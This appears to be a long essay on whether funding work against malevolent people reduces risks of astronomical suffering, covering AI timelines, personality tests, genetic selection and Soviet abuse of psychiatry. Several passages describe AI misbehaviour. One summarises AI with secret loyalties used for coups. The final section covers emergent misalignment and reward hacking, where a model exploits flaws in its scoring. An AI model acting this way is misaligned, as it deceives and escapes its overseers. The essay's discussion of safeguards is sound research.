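A child conceived early in 2027 will turn 35, the minimum age for an American president, in 2062. Selecting that embryo can affect who controls transformative AI only if such AI arrives late or if control of it stays unsettled for decades.

On the fastest forecasts, a child born from a selected embryo would still be in nursery school when AI companies develop an "automated coder". A company has reached this point when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median date as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, gives slightly earlier dates. Its third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 per cent chance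 of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

In November the AI Futures Project (2026) published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The blogger Zvi is a little more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 not far below 50 per cent, and warns that some people are overreacting to recent evidence.

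Progress may be slower than this. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in April that many other researchers have longer timelines, and Halstead's own figures imply a 20 per cent chance of no automated coder by January 2035, when the child will be seven.

An automated coder would also replace only one profession, so AI that transforms all of society could come later. The AI Futures forecasts since August assume that AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or an agreed pause would push the dates back. But even if the automated coder arrived as late as 2035, these delays would have to add another 27 years for the child to turn 35 before AI transformed society.

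More powerful genetic methods would come later still. One is iterated embryo selection, in which scientists turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, cross them and repeat, fitting several generations of selection into a short time. Another is genome synthesis, building a person's DNA from scratch. Althaus and Baumann quote the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who guessed that genome synthesis might arrive between 2030 and 2040. A child produced that way in 2035 would turn 35 in 2070. Both methods would greatly increase the effect of selecting on an accurate genetic score, but they wouldn't make the score itself more accurate.

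### If AI progress is slow

The best reply to the timing objection is that it assumes AI will arrive fairly soon, which may not happen. Even Zvi warns against plans that depend on the crucial events happening in 2027. If AI arrives much later, genetic selection might be common by then, and the scores parents used would depend on data collected decades earlier. Althaus and Baumann therefore consider research on the genetics of malevolence time-sensitive even if powerful methods are decades away. Some of this research would be cheap, such as adding a questionnaire on dark traits to a large health study that already has its participants' DNA.

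This is a good reason not to dismiss the research, but the expected benefit is still small. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that nothing decisive happens before 2062, that 5 per cent of future leaders come from screened embryos, and that screening excludes 2 per cent of the extreme people among them. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction of 0.03 per cent, or about one extreme leader in 3,000. With a score that captured every common variant, it would be about one in 600. A funder could also wait until 2035 and start collecting the data then if AI progress has clearly stalled. Sequencing would probably be cheaper, and the delay would add eight years to a project that takes several decades.

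Research on tests for adults would help sooner, because the people it would apply to are already alive. Even so, a ten-year programme that began in 2027 would end in 2037, two years after the date by which Halstead gives an 80 per cent chance of an automated coder. If transformative AI did not arrive until 2050, researchers would still have 13 years to persuade companies and governments to use the tests, but that might be too short to find out whether people who fail one early in their careers go on to abuse power. A funder who takes the fast forecasts seriously should prefer studies that finish in two or three years, or measures such as background checks that need no new science.

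### The first emulated people

If scientists learn to scan brains and run copies of them on computers, millions of digital workers could be copies of just a few people, because software is easy to duplicate. Althaus and Baumann think it could be disastrous if one of the first people scanned were malevolent.

Screening is unusually well suited to choosing people to emulate, because developers would need only a handful and could turn away thousands of harmless volunteers with little loss. If 1 per cent of volunteers are malevolent and developers pick ten at random, there is almost a 10 per cent chance of including at least one malevolent person. The good test described earlier, which catches 80 per cent of malevolent people, would cut this to about 2 per cent. If malevolent volunteers had learned to beat the test, so that it caught only 20 per cent of them, the chance would still be about 9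 per cent.

An emulation might also be easier to test than a living person. Engineers could put a copy in a staged situation where it seems able to get away with cruelty and see what it does. They could then restore its earlier state before the next test, so that it never learns from previous ones. This would raise serious moral questions if emulations can suffer. Even if the first emulations were not malevolent, Althaus and Baumann note that competition could later favour more ruthless minds.

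However, AI is not developing through brain emulation. The systems behind the forecasts above learn mostly from text and from practice on tasks. If emulation arrives at all, advanced AI may well have developed it, and whoever controlled that AI would then decide whom to scan first. A dictator who wanted to live for ever would be unlikely to let a personality test prevent him from being scanned.

### People who give feedback to AI

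Companies already use human feedback to train AI. Most commonly, many paid raters compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce answers like the ones the raters prefer. Companies also use written principles, ratings by other AI models, and tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems.

Althaus and Baumann had in mind a more concentrated role, in which one person or a small group would guide an increasingly capable AI whose values would depend heavily on theirs. Some proposals for aligning AI include such a role. One is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with copies of an AI to solve problems that neither could solve alone, and developers then train the next AI to imitate the team. Testing a few people for such a role would be practical, and they could hardly object to an intrusive test when so much depended on them.

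An ordinary rater today has nothing like that influence. If one rater in a hundred secretly prefers cruel answers, the other 99 will usually outvote him, so testing thousands of temporary workers would cost a lot and prevent little. The employees who write the principles, choose the training data and can change a model before release most resemble Althaus and Baumann's human guide. There are far fewer of them, and one could do real damage, since fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general. A company could start checking their backgrounds now and require a second person to approve any change to training, which would guard against mistakes as well as malice.

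## How work against malevolence could cause harm

Work against malevolence could do harm even if it kept no malevolent people out of office, for instance by giving a government a new way to discredit its opponents. How much harm a grant might do depends mostly on what it pays for. Tests for malevolence could lead to political abuse, stigma and false confidence, and genetic selection carries other risks. Funding background checks or investigative journalism would avoid most of these problems. But any campaign against malevolent leaders publicises frightening scenarios and encourages people to look for malevolence in their enemies.

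### Branding opponents as psychopaths

Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand political opponents as psychopaths. The Soviet Union did something similar. The human-rights campaigner Robert van Voren writes in *Political Abuse of Psychiatry* (2009) that it locked up about a third of its political prisoners in psychiatric hospitals. According to Human Rights Watch, the authorities in the late 1960s and 1970s typically arrested dissidents on charges such as "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda", sent them for compulsory psychiatric examinations, usually at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, and then held perfunctory trials.

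Soviet doctors mainly diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", as *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (van Voren, 2021) recounts, but they also used psychopathy. An American delegation that examined the Soviet psychiatric system in 1989 found that doctors were stretching their diagnoses to cover normal behaviour. According to *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive* in Psychiatric News, one sign of psychopathy was "unitary activity", which meant strong commitment to a single cause such as political reform. Soviet psychiatrists used "psychopathy" for personality disorders in general, so they were not necessarily accusing reformers of cruelty, but they were treating political conviction as a symptom.

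Van Voren (2016), in *Ending political abuse of psychiatry*, explains why this appealed to the authorities. A hospital stay has no fixed end, so they could hold someone for as long as his views were inconvenient. They also didn't have to answer the arguments of someone they had declared ill. Khrushchev said in 1959 that people who called for opposition to communism were clearly not in a normal mental state. A bad score on a test for malevolence would be just as convenient, because it would suggest that an opponent who talked about freedom only wanted power.

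Whether an accurate test for malevolence would protect falsely accused people, who could take it and pass, depends on who runs it. From 1950 the Soviet Union permitted only one school of psychiatry, led by Andrei Snezhnevsky in Moscow. Van Voren says that its leaders cynically let the state use their profession for repression, but that most ordinary psychiatrists had no contact with foreign colleagues and sincerely believed the dissidents were ill. The abuse therefore didn't require thousands of dishonest doctors. With a brain scan for malevolence, someone would also have to choose the cutoff and interpret the result, and a state that controlled the only laboratory could control both.

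Independent examiners are an obvious safeguard, but a dictatorship can punish them. In 1971 a young psychiatrist, Semyon Gluzman, wrote a report on General Grigorenko, a dissident whom the authorities had declared mentally unfit to stand trial. He concluded that they had hospitalised Grigorenko for political reasons, with no medical justification. According to *Semyon Gluzman and the Unraveling of Soviet Psychiatry*, Gluzman received seven years in a labour camp and three years of internal exile for the report.

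Pressure from abroad worked better. In 1977 the World Psychiatric Association declared that psychiatrists must not take part in the compulsory treatment of people who are not ill, and in 1983 the Soviet society withdrew from the association to avoid expulsion. Van Voren thinks this loss of face played an important part in ending the abuse, which almost entirely stopped when the Soviet Union broke up.

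Political abuse of psychiatry has since returned in Russia on a smaller scale. The Insider's *С 2022 года более 60 человек по политическим делам отправили на принудительное*, an article about a Russian human-rights report, says that by 2025 courts had ordered compulsory psychiatric treatment for 84 defendants in political cases, most of them after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to the report, the Soviet system has not fully returned, but in 2024 Russian courts refused only 137 of 18,202 applications to put people in psychiatric hospitals against their will. Most of these cases were presumably not political, but courts that almost never refuse give little protection to defendants in the cases that are.

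Democracies have misused psychiatry too. Van Voren reports that the Dutch Ministry of Defence tried to silence a social worker by falsifying his psychiatric diagnoses. But he concludes that systematic abuse is limited to countries where the state treats dissent as a threat to a single official view of the world.

A new personality test might matter little in the worst of these countries, since their rulers already have prisons and compliant doctors. It could do more harm where a government still holds elections and needs excuses to exclude candidates. Iran's Guardian Council, for example, vets presidential candidates and rejects most of them. A personality test would give such a body a scientific-looking reason to reject a reformer.

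Several safeguards would help, such as a choice of laboratories, a right of appeal, and a rule that failing the test disqualifies a person only from the post they applied for. These would probably remove most of the danger in a country with independent courts. But someone who funds a test and publishes it cannot control which governments adopt it.

### Judging people by traits they didn't choose

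Screening could also be unfair even if nobody intends to abuse it. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge the objection that tests for malevolence would discriminate against people for innate characteristics they cannot change, instead of judging them by their actions. A man who has felt little empathy all his life but has always treated others decently could lose a job because of a test that measures how his pupils react to a photograph. "Innate" is an exaggeration, because genetic differences account for only part of the variation in personality. But Althaus and Baumann know of no established treatment for malevolence, so a candidate who failed the test could do little about it.

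They reply that employers already select for partly innate traits such as intelligence. That is true, but failing a test for malevolence could make others suspect that a person enjoys torture, which a low score on an intelligence test would not. The person might lose friends and ordinary jobs as well as the chance to be president. Human Rights Watch recommended that the Soviet authorities clear dissidents' psychiatric records, restore their jobs and social security, and exonerate them publicly, which suggests how much of a person's life a false label can damage.

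Employers could avoid most of this by keeping results confidential. Someone who is refused a security clearance, for example, loses a particular job, but the government doesn't announce why. Employers could also test only candidates for a few extremely powerful posts, so that people who failed could still have good careers.

Keeping test results confidential would, however, make screening less effective for elected posts. Althaus and Baumann argue that if people had trusted an accurate test, it could have become common knowledge that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, which would have made their rise less likely. Confidential results can't become common knowledge, so screening for elected posts would have to either expose people to stigma or give up much of its benefit. Appointed posts avoid this problem because a company's board can act on a result without telling anyone else.

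Some of Althaus and Baumann's other suggestions would label many people who will never hold power. They propose that sperm banks test donors for dark traits and display the results prominently, and that personal genomics companies such as 23andMe offer the tests to their customers, which would provide data for genetic research. In 2023, hackers obtained personal information about 6.9 million 23andMe customers. A leaked list of people with high psychopathy scores could harm the people on it for decades, though researchers could reduce this danger by collecting answers without names.

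Althaus and Baumann are more wary of using criminal records as a stand-in for malevolence, which they say could easily backfire and do great harm. Records depend on whom the police choose to arrest as well as on how people behave, so a measure based on them could make a heavily policed minority look malevolent.

### False assurance

Organisations may relax other precautions after they start using a test, as the National Research Council warned about the polygraph. The harm from this depends on how well the test works.

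Suppose 1 per cent of candidates for chief executive are malevolent, and the company requires a second director to approve every major decision, which prevents half the harm a malevolent chief executive would do. The board then introduces a test for malevolence and, feeling safe, drops the second approval. With the good test described earlier, about 0.2 per cent of those who pass are malevolent, so expected harm falls by more than half even without the second approval. But if malevolent candidates have learned to beat the test, 0.9 per cent of those who pass are malevolent, and expected harm rises by almost 80 per cent.

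Skilled deceivers gain most from a bad test, because they could cite their result whenever anyone accused them of cruelty. Althaus and Baumann think the media already cause a similar problem by depicting psychopaths as impulsive serial killers, who are relatively easy to recognise. People who expect a psychopath to look like that may trust a calm and charming one. A test developed on violent prisoners could also miss calm and charming psychopaths, and its result would carry much more authority than a media portrayal.

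A company can largely prevent false assurance from a malevolence test by ruling that a pass never replaces another safeguard. Elections are harder to protect, because candidates could advertise their results and voters could believe them. Background checks can also give false assurance, though people are probably less likely to think that a clean record proves someone is kind than that a passed test does.

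### When only careful organisations screen

If psychopathic or narcissistic leaders are useful to their organisations, as Althaus and Baumann suggest, a party that screens them out may lose elections to one that welcomes them, and screening would then give malevolent people more power. Nineteenth-century factory owners faced a similar problem. Those who refused to employ children had higher costs than their competitors until child labour laws applied to everyone.

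It is unclear whether dark traits help the organisation or only the person who has them. A psychopath may just be good at taking jobs and credit from more useful colleagues, in which case a company would gain from keeping him out, whatever its rivals did. Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders but no better at leading, which fits this explanation. But studies of ordinary managers are weak evidence about extreme cases, such as a founder whose bullying gets his company to a breakthrough first.

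Uneven screening can do harm even if dark traits are useless to organisations, because rejected candidates go elsewhere. A malevolent researcher whom a careful AI company turns away may join a rival with weaker security. If his chance of causing a disaster is 1 in 100 at the careful company and 1 in 20 at the rival, rejecting him makes him five times as likely to cause one. Rejecting him could instead reduce the danger if the rival's AI were far less powerful.

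Screening by a few organisations could still be valuable if they control the most powerful systems, but it is less likely to be if a dozen companies are about equally advanced. A law requiring every AI company in a country to screen its staff would remove the problem within that country, though not between countries. Companies could also warn one another about people they had rejected, but that would amount to a blacklist, and an innocent person who failed one test might never work in the field again.

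### Losing useful traits and suppressing dissent

Some of the traits that make people dangerous may be useful in moderation. Althaus and Baumann accept that some narcissism and Machiavellianism may benefit entrepreneurs and politicians, and that very trusting people are easy to exploit. Ruthlessness may also help nuclear deterrence, because enemies might not believe that a country that chose only gentle leaders would retaliate. However, a government can make retaliation credible in other ways, such as giving submarine commanders orders in advance, and a ruthless leader may be more likely to start a nuclear war.

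Althaus and Baumann think that using genetic selection to shift the average personality by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good. Even if everyone followed their 99th-percentile rule, the average score would fall by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

They also appeal to the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed as a check for bias towards the status quo. Anyone who objects to reducing a trait should say whether increasing it would be better and, if not, why the present amount is right. The test works well for sadism, since hardly anyone thinks more of it would be better. It is less convincing for Machiavellianism, because a moderate amount may be best for a diplomat who sometimes has to bluff.

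Althaus and Baumann therefore suggest that selecting against sadism alone might be better. That would be difficult, because dark traits are genetically correlated and selecting against one tends to reduce the others. It would also do little about cold, manipulative people who take no pleasure in cruelty but would kill millions to stay in power.

The most frightening misuse they describe is a state that brands all rebellion and independence as "antisocial tendencies" and selects against them, which could make extreme totalitarianism possible. Such a state could build on the scores geneticists already have for antisocial behaviour. The one Tielbeek and colleagues built was associated with criminal convictions. Where protest is a crime, a score based on convictions would partly measure willingness to protest.

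Current polygenic scores are too weak to prevent many tyrants and far too weak to breed an obedient population. Research that made them accurate enough to help with prevention would also make them more useful to a dictator, who could ignore any rule about the 99th percentile.

Althaus and Baumann worry that even raising the possibility of selecting for personality might inspire misuse, and that people might come to see those with or without genetic enhancements as less than human. A funder can avoid these dangers by not paying for genetic research, and would lose little if transformative AI is likely to arrive before the selected children grow up.

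### Giving people ideas

Buhler raises the concern that work on unlikely disasters can make them more likely by drawing attention to them. In a well-known example from terrorism, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague in 1999 that they had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept expressing concern about how easily they could be made. Similarly, a future dictator might first learn from a warning that AI and mind uploading could let him rule for ever.

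Mind uploading seems likely to appeal to some malevolent people. In a 2020 study by Laakasuo and colleagues, people who were more Machiavellian approved of it more. But the researchers mainly measured whether participants condemned it morally, not whether they wanted it for themselves.

On the other hand, rulers would probably learn little from a general warning about immortal tyrants, since the advantage of living for ever is obvious and such tyrants are common in science fiction. Knowing that an AI could keep a dictator in power also does not help anyone build such an AI. A detailed account of how to steal an AI model or take over a company's security team would be much more dangerous, but its writers could restrict it to those responsible for defence.

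Researchers should not extend this secrecy to tests for malevolence. If a government kept its test secret, outsiders could not check whether it was using the test against dissidents. They would need to know how the test worked and how often it was wrong, but a malevolent candidate would want the same information in order to beat it. This is another reason to prefer investigative journalism and background checks, which require neither secret methods nor discussion of galaxy-wide dictatorships.

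### Making it harder to bargain

Governments often have to negotiate with dangerous leaders. If voters believe that a foreign leader is a sadist, their government will find it harder to offer him a concession, and he may doubt that it would keep a promise to someone it considers evil. Calling him malevolent may do more damage than calling his policies aggressive, because it implies a lasting defect of character and so suggests that no agreement could work. This matters for s-risks because either side might carry out its threats if bargaining fails.

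Althaus and Baumann observe that people are already too eager to see their political opponents as inherently malevolent, and that they overlook the misdeeds of their own side. People who learn about the Dark Tetrad would therefore probably notice its traits in foreign leaders sooner than in their own.

But refusing to recognise malevolence is dangerous too, as Chamberlain's trust in Hitler shows. Negotiators who know that a leader will cheat can insist on inspections or ask him to make his concessions first. Harsh language also doesn't have to end negotiations. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and four years later signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. But Reagan was condemning a system, and Gorbachev had come to power since then. It might have been harder to make a deal with a leader whom American psychiatrists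 had declared a psychopath.

The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater rule would limit this harm. It forbids members to give a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and been authorised to give it. Some psychologists object that this deprives the public of useful warnings about politicians. A funder could follow the rule and still do most of the work. It could pay for checks on candidates at home and for reporting on what leaders have done, but not for psychological profiles of foreign rulers. Politicians could still use the word "psychopath" for their own purposes.

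### Making a large future more likely

A further objection, for people who focus on s-risks, is that reducing malevolence could increase future suffering by making extinction less likely. A malevolent leader might start a war that killed everyone, or recklessly release an AI that did. This would be a catastrophe, but it would also prevent humanity from spreading through space and causing suffering there. Buhler thinks malevolent people are much more likely to cause existential catastrophes than astronomical suffering. If most of those catastrophes would be extinction, the main effect of keeping malevolent people from power may be to make it more likely that humanity survives and spreads through space, with whatever suffering that involves.

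Many people would welcome a lower risk of extinction. If happiness can outweigh suffering, and the future will probably contain far more happiness than suffering, preventing extinction is an added benefit. The objection is stronger for people with suffering-focused views, who give special weight to preventing suffering. Some of them think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme enough suffering, so they might regard a thousand happy planets and one planet of torture as worse than an empty universe.

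One argument for such views starts from a world in which everyone has a wonderful life. If happiness and suffering add up, a second world full of people in constant agony would be better than the first, provided it also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Many people find this impossible to accept. But if no amount of happiness can outweigh one life of agony, an empty universe would be better than a nearly perfect one in which one person lived in agony, which is also hard to accept. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several principles for comparing such worlds can't all be true, though each seems very hard to deny. This is a reason not to be confident in any of these views.

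Even someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might doubt that a large future would be good. If a very good future requires many things to go right, while suffering is easy to produce, most futures that fall short could contain much suffering and little that makes up for it.

A short calculation shows when the objection succeeds for a funder who cares only about reducing suffering. Let B be the expected suffering in the future if the malevolent person never gains power. If he does gain power, he causes extinction with probability e, and with probability s he sets up a lasting regime containing an amount of suffering S. Otherwise the future is much as it would have been without him. Suppose, for now, that extinction would leave no suffering.

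Keeping him from power then prevents s × (S − B) of expected suffering by replacing his regime with an ordinary future, but adds e × B by replacing extinction with an ordinary future. The work reduces expected suffering overall only if S/B is greater than 1 + e/s. If he is ten times as likely to cause extinction as to set up such a regime, the regime must contain more than eleven times as much suffering as an ordinary future.

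A sadist who used a whole galaxy to produce pain would easily exceed this threshold. One who cared only about suffering he could watch might fall below it, since an ordinary civilisation could cause more suffering through indifference. If so, keeping him from power would increase expected suffering.

Extinction would not end all suffering, though. Wild animals might survive, and aliens or the AI that killed humanity might spread through space instead. If they would cause 30 per cent as much suffering as humanity on average, the threshold in the example falls from eleven to eight. If they would cause more suffering than humanity, preventing extinction would reduce suffering and the objection would fail. Aliens would probably start spreading much later and reach a smaller part of the universe, but nobody knows how likely they are to exist or how they would behave.

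The calculation also leaves out disasters that fall short of extinction. A nuclear war is far more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone. The survivors might become crueller and less willing to cooperate, and their descendants might take those habits into space. In that case, a malevolent leader who caused the war would have made the future worse, though the war might also leave humanity too weak to colonise space.

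Buhler replies that the aims of reducing extinction risk and reducing s-risk overlap unusually well in work against malevolence. Preventing pandemics from killing everyone is valuable mainly if humanity's future is worth having. Keeping malevolent people away from powerful AI also prevents outcomes worse than extinction, so its value doesn't depend entirely on whether human expansion is good. It can therefore be supported both by people who hope humanity will flourish across the galaxy and by people who fear it will spread torture there.

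This is a good reason for the two groups to cooperate, but it doesn't show whether a particular grant would reduce suffering. If extinction is by far the more likely result, the work could increase expected suffering even if both groups support it. That wouldn't make it right to help dangerous people or welcome extinction. Trying to make extinction more likely would betray nearly everyone else, discredit efforts to reduce suffering, and risk causing smaller disasters that make the survivors more cruel. A suffering-focused funder can instead choose projects carefully.

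Projects aimed at recklessness would mostly reduce the risk of extinction, by preventing accidents and wars. Projects aimed at sadism, vengefulness or the desire to rule for ever would do more to prevent a future designed to contain suffering. A test developed on prisoners might detect mainly impulsiveness. Such a test would be a particularly poor use of money for a funder trying to prevent astronomical suffering, because it would exclude the people most likely to destroy the world by accident but miss sadists who are patient.

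## What the work would add and what it would displace

Security staff at AI companies already stop many malevolent people, because defences against ordinary thieves also work against sadists. A grant for reducing malevolence deserves credit only for results that would not have happened without it. The grant also uses money and people that could have gone to other ways of preventing astronomical suffering. Work against malevolence could therefore succeed and still be a poor choice, either because somebody else would have prevented the same disasters or because the money would have prevented worse ones elsewhere.

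### What ordinary security would stop anyway

A malevolent person might get hold of an AI company's technology by breaking into its systems or by buying the technology from a non-malevolent hacker who stole it. Buhler thinks the second is more likely. Stricter limits on who can copy an AI model would help against both, without anyone needing to know about the thief's personality. Buhler expects similar examples in other areas of AI governance.

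Suppose a malevolent person could gain control of a powerful AI in 100 equally likely ways, and ordinary security blocks 80 of them. A screening programme that would block 40 of the 100 on its own would then block only 8 more, assuming it stops the same 40 per cent of the remaining 20. It would add fewer if it mostly caught clumsy offenders whom good security would also catch. But it could add more than 8 if most of the remaining danger came from trusted employees, because a company has to let them in.

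Security specialists already worry about employees, who are often the weakest part of a secure system, and recommend background checks. But an employee who leaks a model may not be malevolent. They may have taken a bribe or given in to a threat, and a test for malevolence would not identify them. Buhler suggests looking for malevolent traits anyway because they may be easier to detect than other weaknesses, but considers this the weakest argument for focusing on malevolence. Current tests for these traits are also inaccurate, which further weakens the argument.

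Buhler argues more convincingly that ordinary AI governance leaves a gap. Much of that work aims to stop companies from being careless, for instance by discouraging them from cutting corners on safety. This does little to stop someone who carefully plans to cause harm.

### Safeguards that restrain anyone

Other safeguards apply to people who cause harm on purpose. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Forethought, which published it, considers the leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try.

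The report describes three dangers. A leader whose AI workforce was loyal only to him would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants. An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, serving a particular person without its other users knowing. Finally, a few people could get exclusive access to AI that surpassed human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking.

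Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several groups. They also want governments to oversee the leading projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, so that someone who corrupted one supplier's AI would control only part of an army.

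These measures would work against fanatics and ordinary people made cruel by power, as well as psychopaths. They also give a government no excuse to declare its opponents mentally defective. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists plans for further work with AI companies on safeguards against power grabs, so a funder could pay for this work directly.

Sharing control can greatly reduce the risk from malevolent people without any test of character. Suppose 1 in 100 people eligible for a post is malevolent, and a dangerous action needs the approval of three eligible people chosen at random. The chance that all three are malevolent is one in a million. By comparison, the good test described earlier reduces the chance that a person in sole charge is malevolent from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 450.

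If three people shared control, the real risk would be much higher than one in a million, because a malevolent leader may choose the other two himself, and ordinary people often approve things they dislike when a superior insists. Shared control works best when the people who share it owe their jobs to different institutions, as judges and ministers do in some countries.

Elected leaders are particularly hard to restrain because they have legal power over many of the safeguards. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes military coups and private AI-controlled armies from a more gradual process, in which an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. A president might replace the officials who audit his AI systems with loyalists, and each appointment could be legal.

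### Political reform

Constitutions have long been designed to restrain whoever is in power. Althaus and Baumann observe that much of political science is about keeping power from concentrating in the wrong hands, so they suspect that people have already found many of the best measures.

They still see room for improvement, for instance in preventing revolutions and other instability. In stable democracies, electoral reform might reward politicians for cooperating with other parties and make politics less adversarial, which would reduce the advantage of ruthless candidates.

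Althaus and Baumann also mention choosing leaders at random. Leaders chosen this way would be, on average, as malevolent as the population they came from, which could be an improvement if competition for power favours malevolent people. Nobody could improve their chances by pretending to be kind. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot. Few countries would choose a president this way, because a lottery ignores competence, but an AI company could choose some members of an oversight board by lot from a list of qualified people.

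Most of these reforms would be worth supporting even if no politician were malevolent, so other people have reasons to back them and an s-risk funder would add less. DiGiovanni warns that a problem can look neglected even though people are already doing the most useful work on it for other reasons. His example is reducing political polarisation. This may well reduce s-risks, but many people who have never heard of s-risks already work on it because they want better government.

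### What a check on character would add

Harris, who favours developing better tests, thinks work on dangerous individuals is necessary even with good governance. She was responding to an interview in which the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was convicted of fraud in 2023. MacAskill said he now put even more weight on governance, meaning oversight, feedback and good incentives. Harris agrees that these matter but doesn't believe they would fully protect an organisation from a malevolent person.

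FTX offers some support for both views. Better financial controls could have revealed that customers' money was missing, whatever the founder's personality. But the company had outside auditors, and its founder was in a good position to keep its internal controls weak. Choosing someone else to run the company might have prevented the fraud, but nobody had chosen the founder for the job, since he started the company himself.

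Character checks are most likely to add something when a board or party is about to appoint someone who will be able to weaken the other safeguards. A new chief executive, for example, may be able to choose the head of security and decide how much outsiders can see. If the board learns beforehand that a candidate threatened staff in his last two jobs, it can appoint someone else instead of hoping that he leaves the safeguards intact.

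Some powers are also hard to divide. The American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval, so the main protection against a president who would use them out of spite is not to elect one. Congress could require a second person's approval, which would also protect against confused or reckless presidents, but this might slow a nuclear response in an emergency.

A third kind of case is cruelty that the law permits. Safeguards against coups would not stop a lawful government from using AI to make its prisons more brutal or to threaten other countries. An auditor would have no violation to report, and the leader's character would matter a great deal.

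Founders and heads of state are also among the hardest people to test, since they can usually refuse. For the part of the problem that ordinary safeguards miss, there is therefore a much stronger case for investigative reporting and background checks on people about to be appointed than for research on brain scans.

### Whether the work is neglected

A neglected problem often has good opportunities that nobody has taken. 80,000 Hours knows of very little work on malevolent people as a risk to the long-term future, and *What is malevolence?* reports that almost no published studies examine malevolent traits with that risk in mind.

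McAuliffe, the psychologist who became pessimistic about better tests, doesn't think the subject is neglected at all. Psychologists who study personality, child development and hiring have long tried to measure malevolence and to stop people from faking their answers. They have put considerable effort into forced-choice questionnaires, for example. He thinks a sympathetic academic with ordinary research funding might do more good by studying this topic than another. But he sees limited value in people changing careers to work on it, or in funding it with grants that would otherwise go to other causes effective altruists support.

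Harris accepts this for questionnaires but not for tests that people can't easily fake. Hardly any of the security clearances she knows of include such a test, apart from careful background checks and perhaps some covert tests of behaviour. Many leaders of organisations developing transformative AI don't face even the scrutiny of a clearance. She also cites a review of nonprofit scandals, which found that all the preventive measures researchers had studied and promoted, such as audits, applied to whole organisations. The review encouraged more research on measures aimed at individuals.

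Althaus and Baumann make a similar distinction. They concede that opposing malevolence in general is not new, since most parents and religions already discourage people from being evil. But they consider their proposals more targeted and more neglected. For example, the UK Biobank, a very large health study, records participants' coffee and cereal preferences but doesn't measure their dark traits.

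Neglect is encouraging only if other people have overlooked a good opportunity, and they may instead have considered it and decided that it wouldn't work. Harris finds two explanations for the lack of research on dangerous individuals most convincing, which are that the work may be intractable and that the public and politicians may not accept it. She thinks these reasons are too weak to justify so little research. But they seem strong enough to explain why few employers have invested in brain scans, and a funder who paid for the scans would face the same obstacles.

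Companies already buy personality tests for hiring, so a business that invented a reliable, hard-to-fake test for malevolence could probably sell it. If private investors would pay to develop the test, a charitable grant would add little. If they wouldn't, they may doubt that the test is possible. But investors would also ignore a test that was useful only for a handful of very powerful posts, and charitable money would be better spent on that kind of test.

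Althaus and Baumann argue for working on personality instead of ideology or political systems partly because those fields are already crowded, though they accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly done more damage. They say tens of millions of people already oppose such ideologies or work for political stability and the rule of law, so many of the most cost-effective projects have probably been found. They also call the promotion of democracy "rather crowded".

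That was in 2020. *What Future for International Democracy Support?* (Carothers, Kleinfeld and Youngs, 2025) describes the Trump administration and the governments of other major democracies as stepping back from important diplomatic and aid commitments. Some good projects, such as election monitoring groups or newspapers that investigate corruption, may have lost their main sponsor. A million dollars could keep a few of them going, though it would be a tiny fraction of what governments used to spend.

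### What else the money could do

Besides political reform, people who want to prevent s-risks can support several kinds of work that have little to do with malevolent humans. DiGiovanni thinks work targeted at a particular cause of suffering may be preferable to broad efforts, which could change many things about the future and so backfire. He considers research on AI designs that reduce the chance of destructive conflicts or near misses to be among the most robust targeted projects.

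The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) considers safe Pareto improvements, an idea from research on conflict, promising. A safe Pareto improvement changes how two sides bargain so that, whatever they would have done, neither ends up worse off than without the change. For example, two states about to go to war might agree to accept the outcome that a reliable simulation of the war predicts. The stronger state would still get its way, but nobody would die. Two AI systems could similarly agree to replace a threatened atrocity with something harmless.

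By the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk had started drafting policies for AI companies that would make their systems more likely to bargain in this way. It has also studied how the idea could be undermined by attempts to promote it. The Center still has to persuade companies to adopt the policies.

A sadist might refuse to settle a conflict by simulated war, because it would deprive him of the suffering he wanted. The method helps when both sides want to avoid destruction. Research on bargaining therefore can't fully replace work on malevolence, though it deals with conflicts that would arise even if every human involved were kind.

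Research on cruel tendencies in AI models has produced more results. The Center on Long-Term Risk helped discover emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in general. It then led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The model learns to behave that way when asked, and is less likely to do so once developers remove the instruction. According to the centre, Anthropic found the method effective against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work, and against the wider misbehaviour that can follow.

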